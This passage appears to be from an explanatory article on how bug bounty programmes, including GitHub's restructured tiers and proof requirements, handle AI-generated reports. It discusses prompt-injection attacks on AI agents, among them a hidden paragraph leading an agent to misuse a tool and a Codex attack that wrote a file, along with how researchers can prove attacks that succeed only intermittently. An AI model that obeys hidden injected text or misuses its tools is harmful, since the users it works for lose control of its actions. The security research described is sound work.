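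GitHub kept its existing programme open, but announced in July that researchers with a record of good work would join a permanent, invitation-only one with higher rewards, faster answers and closer contact with its engineers (GitHub, 2026). The invitation-only programme pays $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for a medium one, $20,000 for a high one and at least $30,000 for a critical one, according to the rates reproduced in soheilpro's thread *Restructuring GitHub's bug bounty program*. TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026) puts these rates at roughly three to four times what everyone else now gets.

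GitHub's *Raising the bar* advises everyone else to build a working proof of concept before submitting anything: "One well-researched, validated finding is worth more than 10 speculative ones". Anthropic's rules already require this.

These limits are aimed at bad reports, and not every report that involved AI is bad. *We built a hackbot* (2026) reports that its bounty hunters' agents at first only sped up the hunters' own work, but began finding real bugs independently with Claude 4.6. Hacktron's break-in is another example. Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries in the autumn of 2026. Until a maintainer is told of a flaw, its entry contains only a date and a hash, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the finding but lets Anthropic prove later that it hasn't changed the text. Maintainers who receive such a list have a lot of work to do even if every entry is correct.

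Requiring working proof is a good way to screen reports of ordinary bugs. A faulty access check fails every time, so an honest researcher spends an hour proving it, while someone who pasted in a chatbot's guess has nothing to send. The requirement is much harder to meet when an attack succeeds only sometimes. If a hijack works in one run out of ten and a busy reviewer tries it three times, the chance of seeing it work at least once is 27%. The other 73% of the time, a true report looks the same as an invented one, and this year the reviewer has probably just read many invented ones.

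Reviewers are likely to try more times to reproduce a finding from one of GitHub's invited researchers, whose record they know, than the same finding from a newcomer. GitHub also pays the invited researcher more if the finding is confirmed.

A researcher can improve her odds by splitting the proof into two parts. First she records how often the attack succeeds against the model, listing every attempt. Then she makes the same tool call herself, without the model, and shows that the software carries it out every time when it should block it. This would have suited the Codex attack that the model refused when Bugcrowd's staff tested it, because the command that wrote the file worked whether or not a model had chosen it.

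The method works only if the researcher can identify a faulty check. If a hidden paragraph gets an agent to misuse a tool that works as intended, her only evidence is the attack's success rate. If the attack succeeds in one run out of ten, OpenAI's 50% rule excludes her report, however many logs she attaches.
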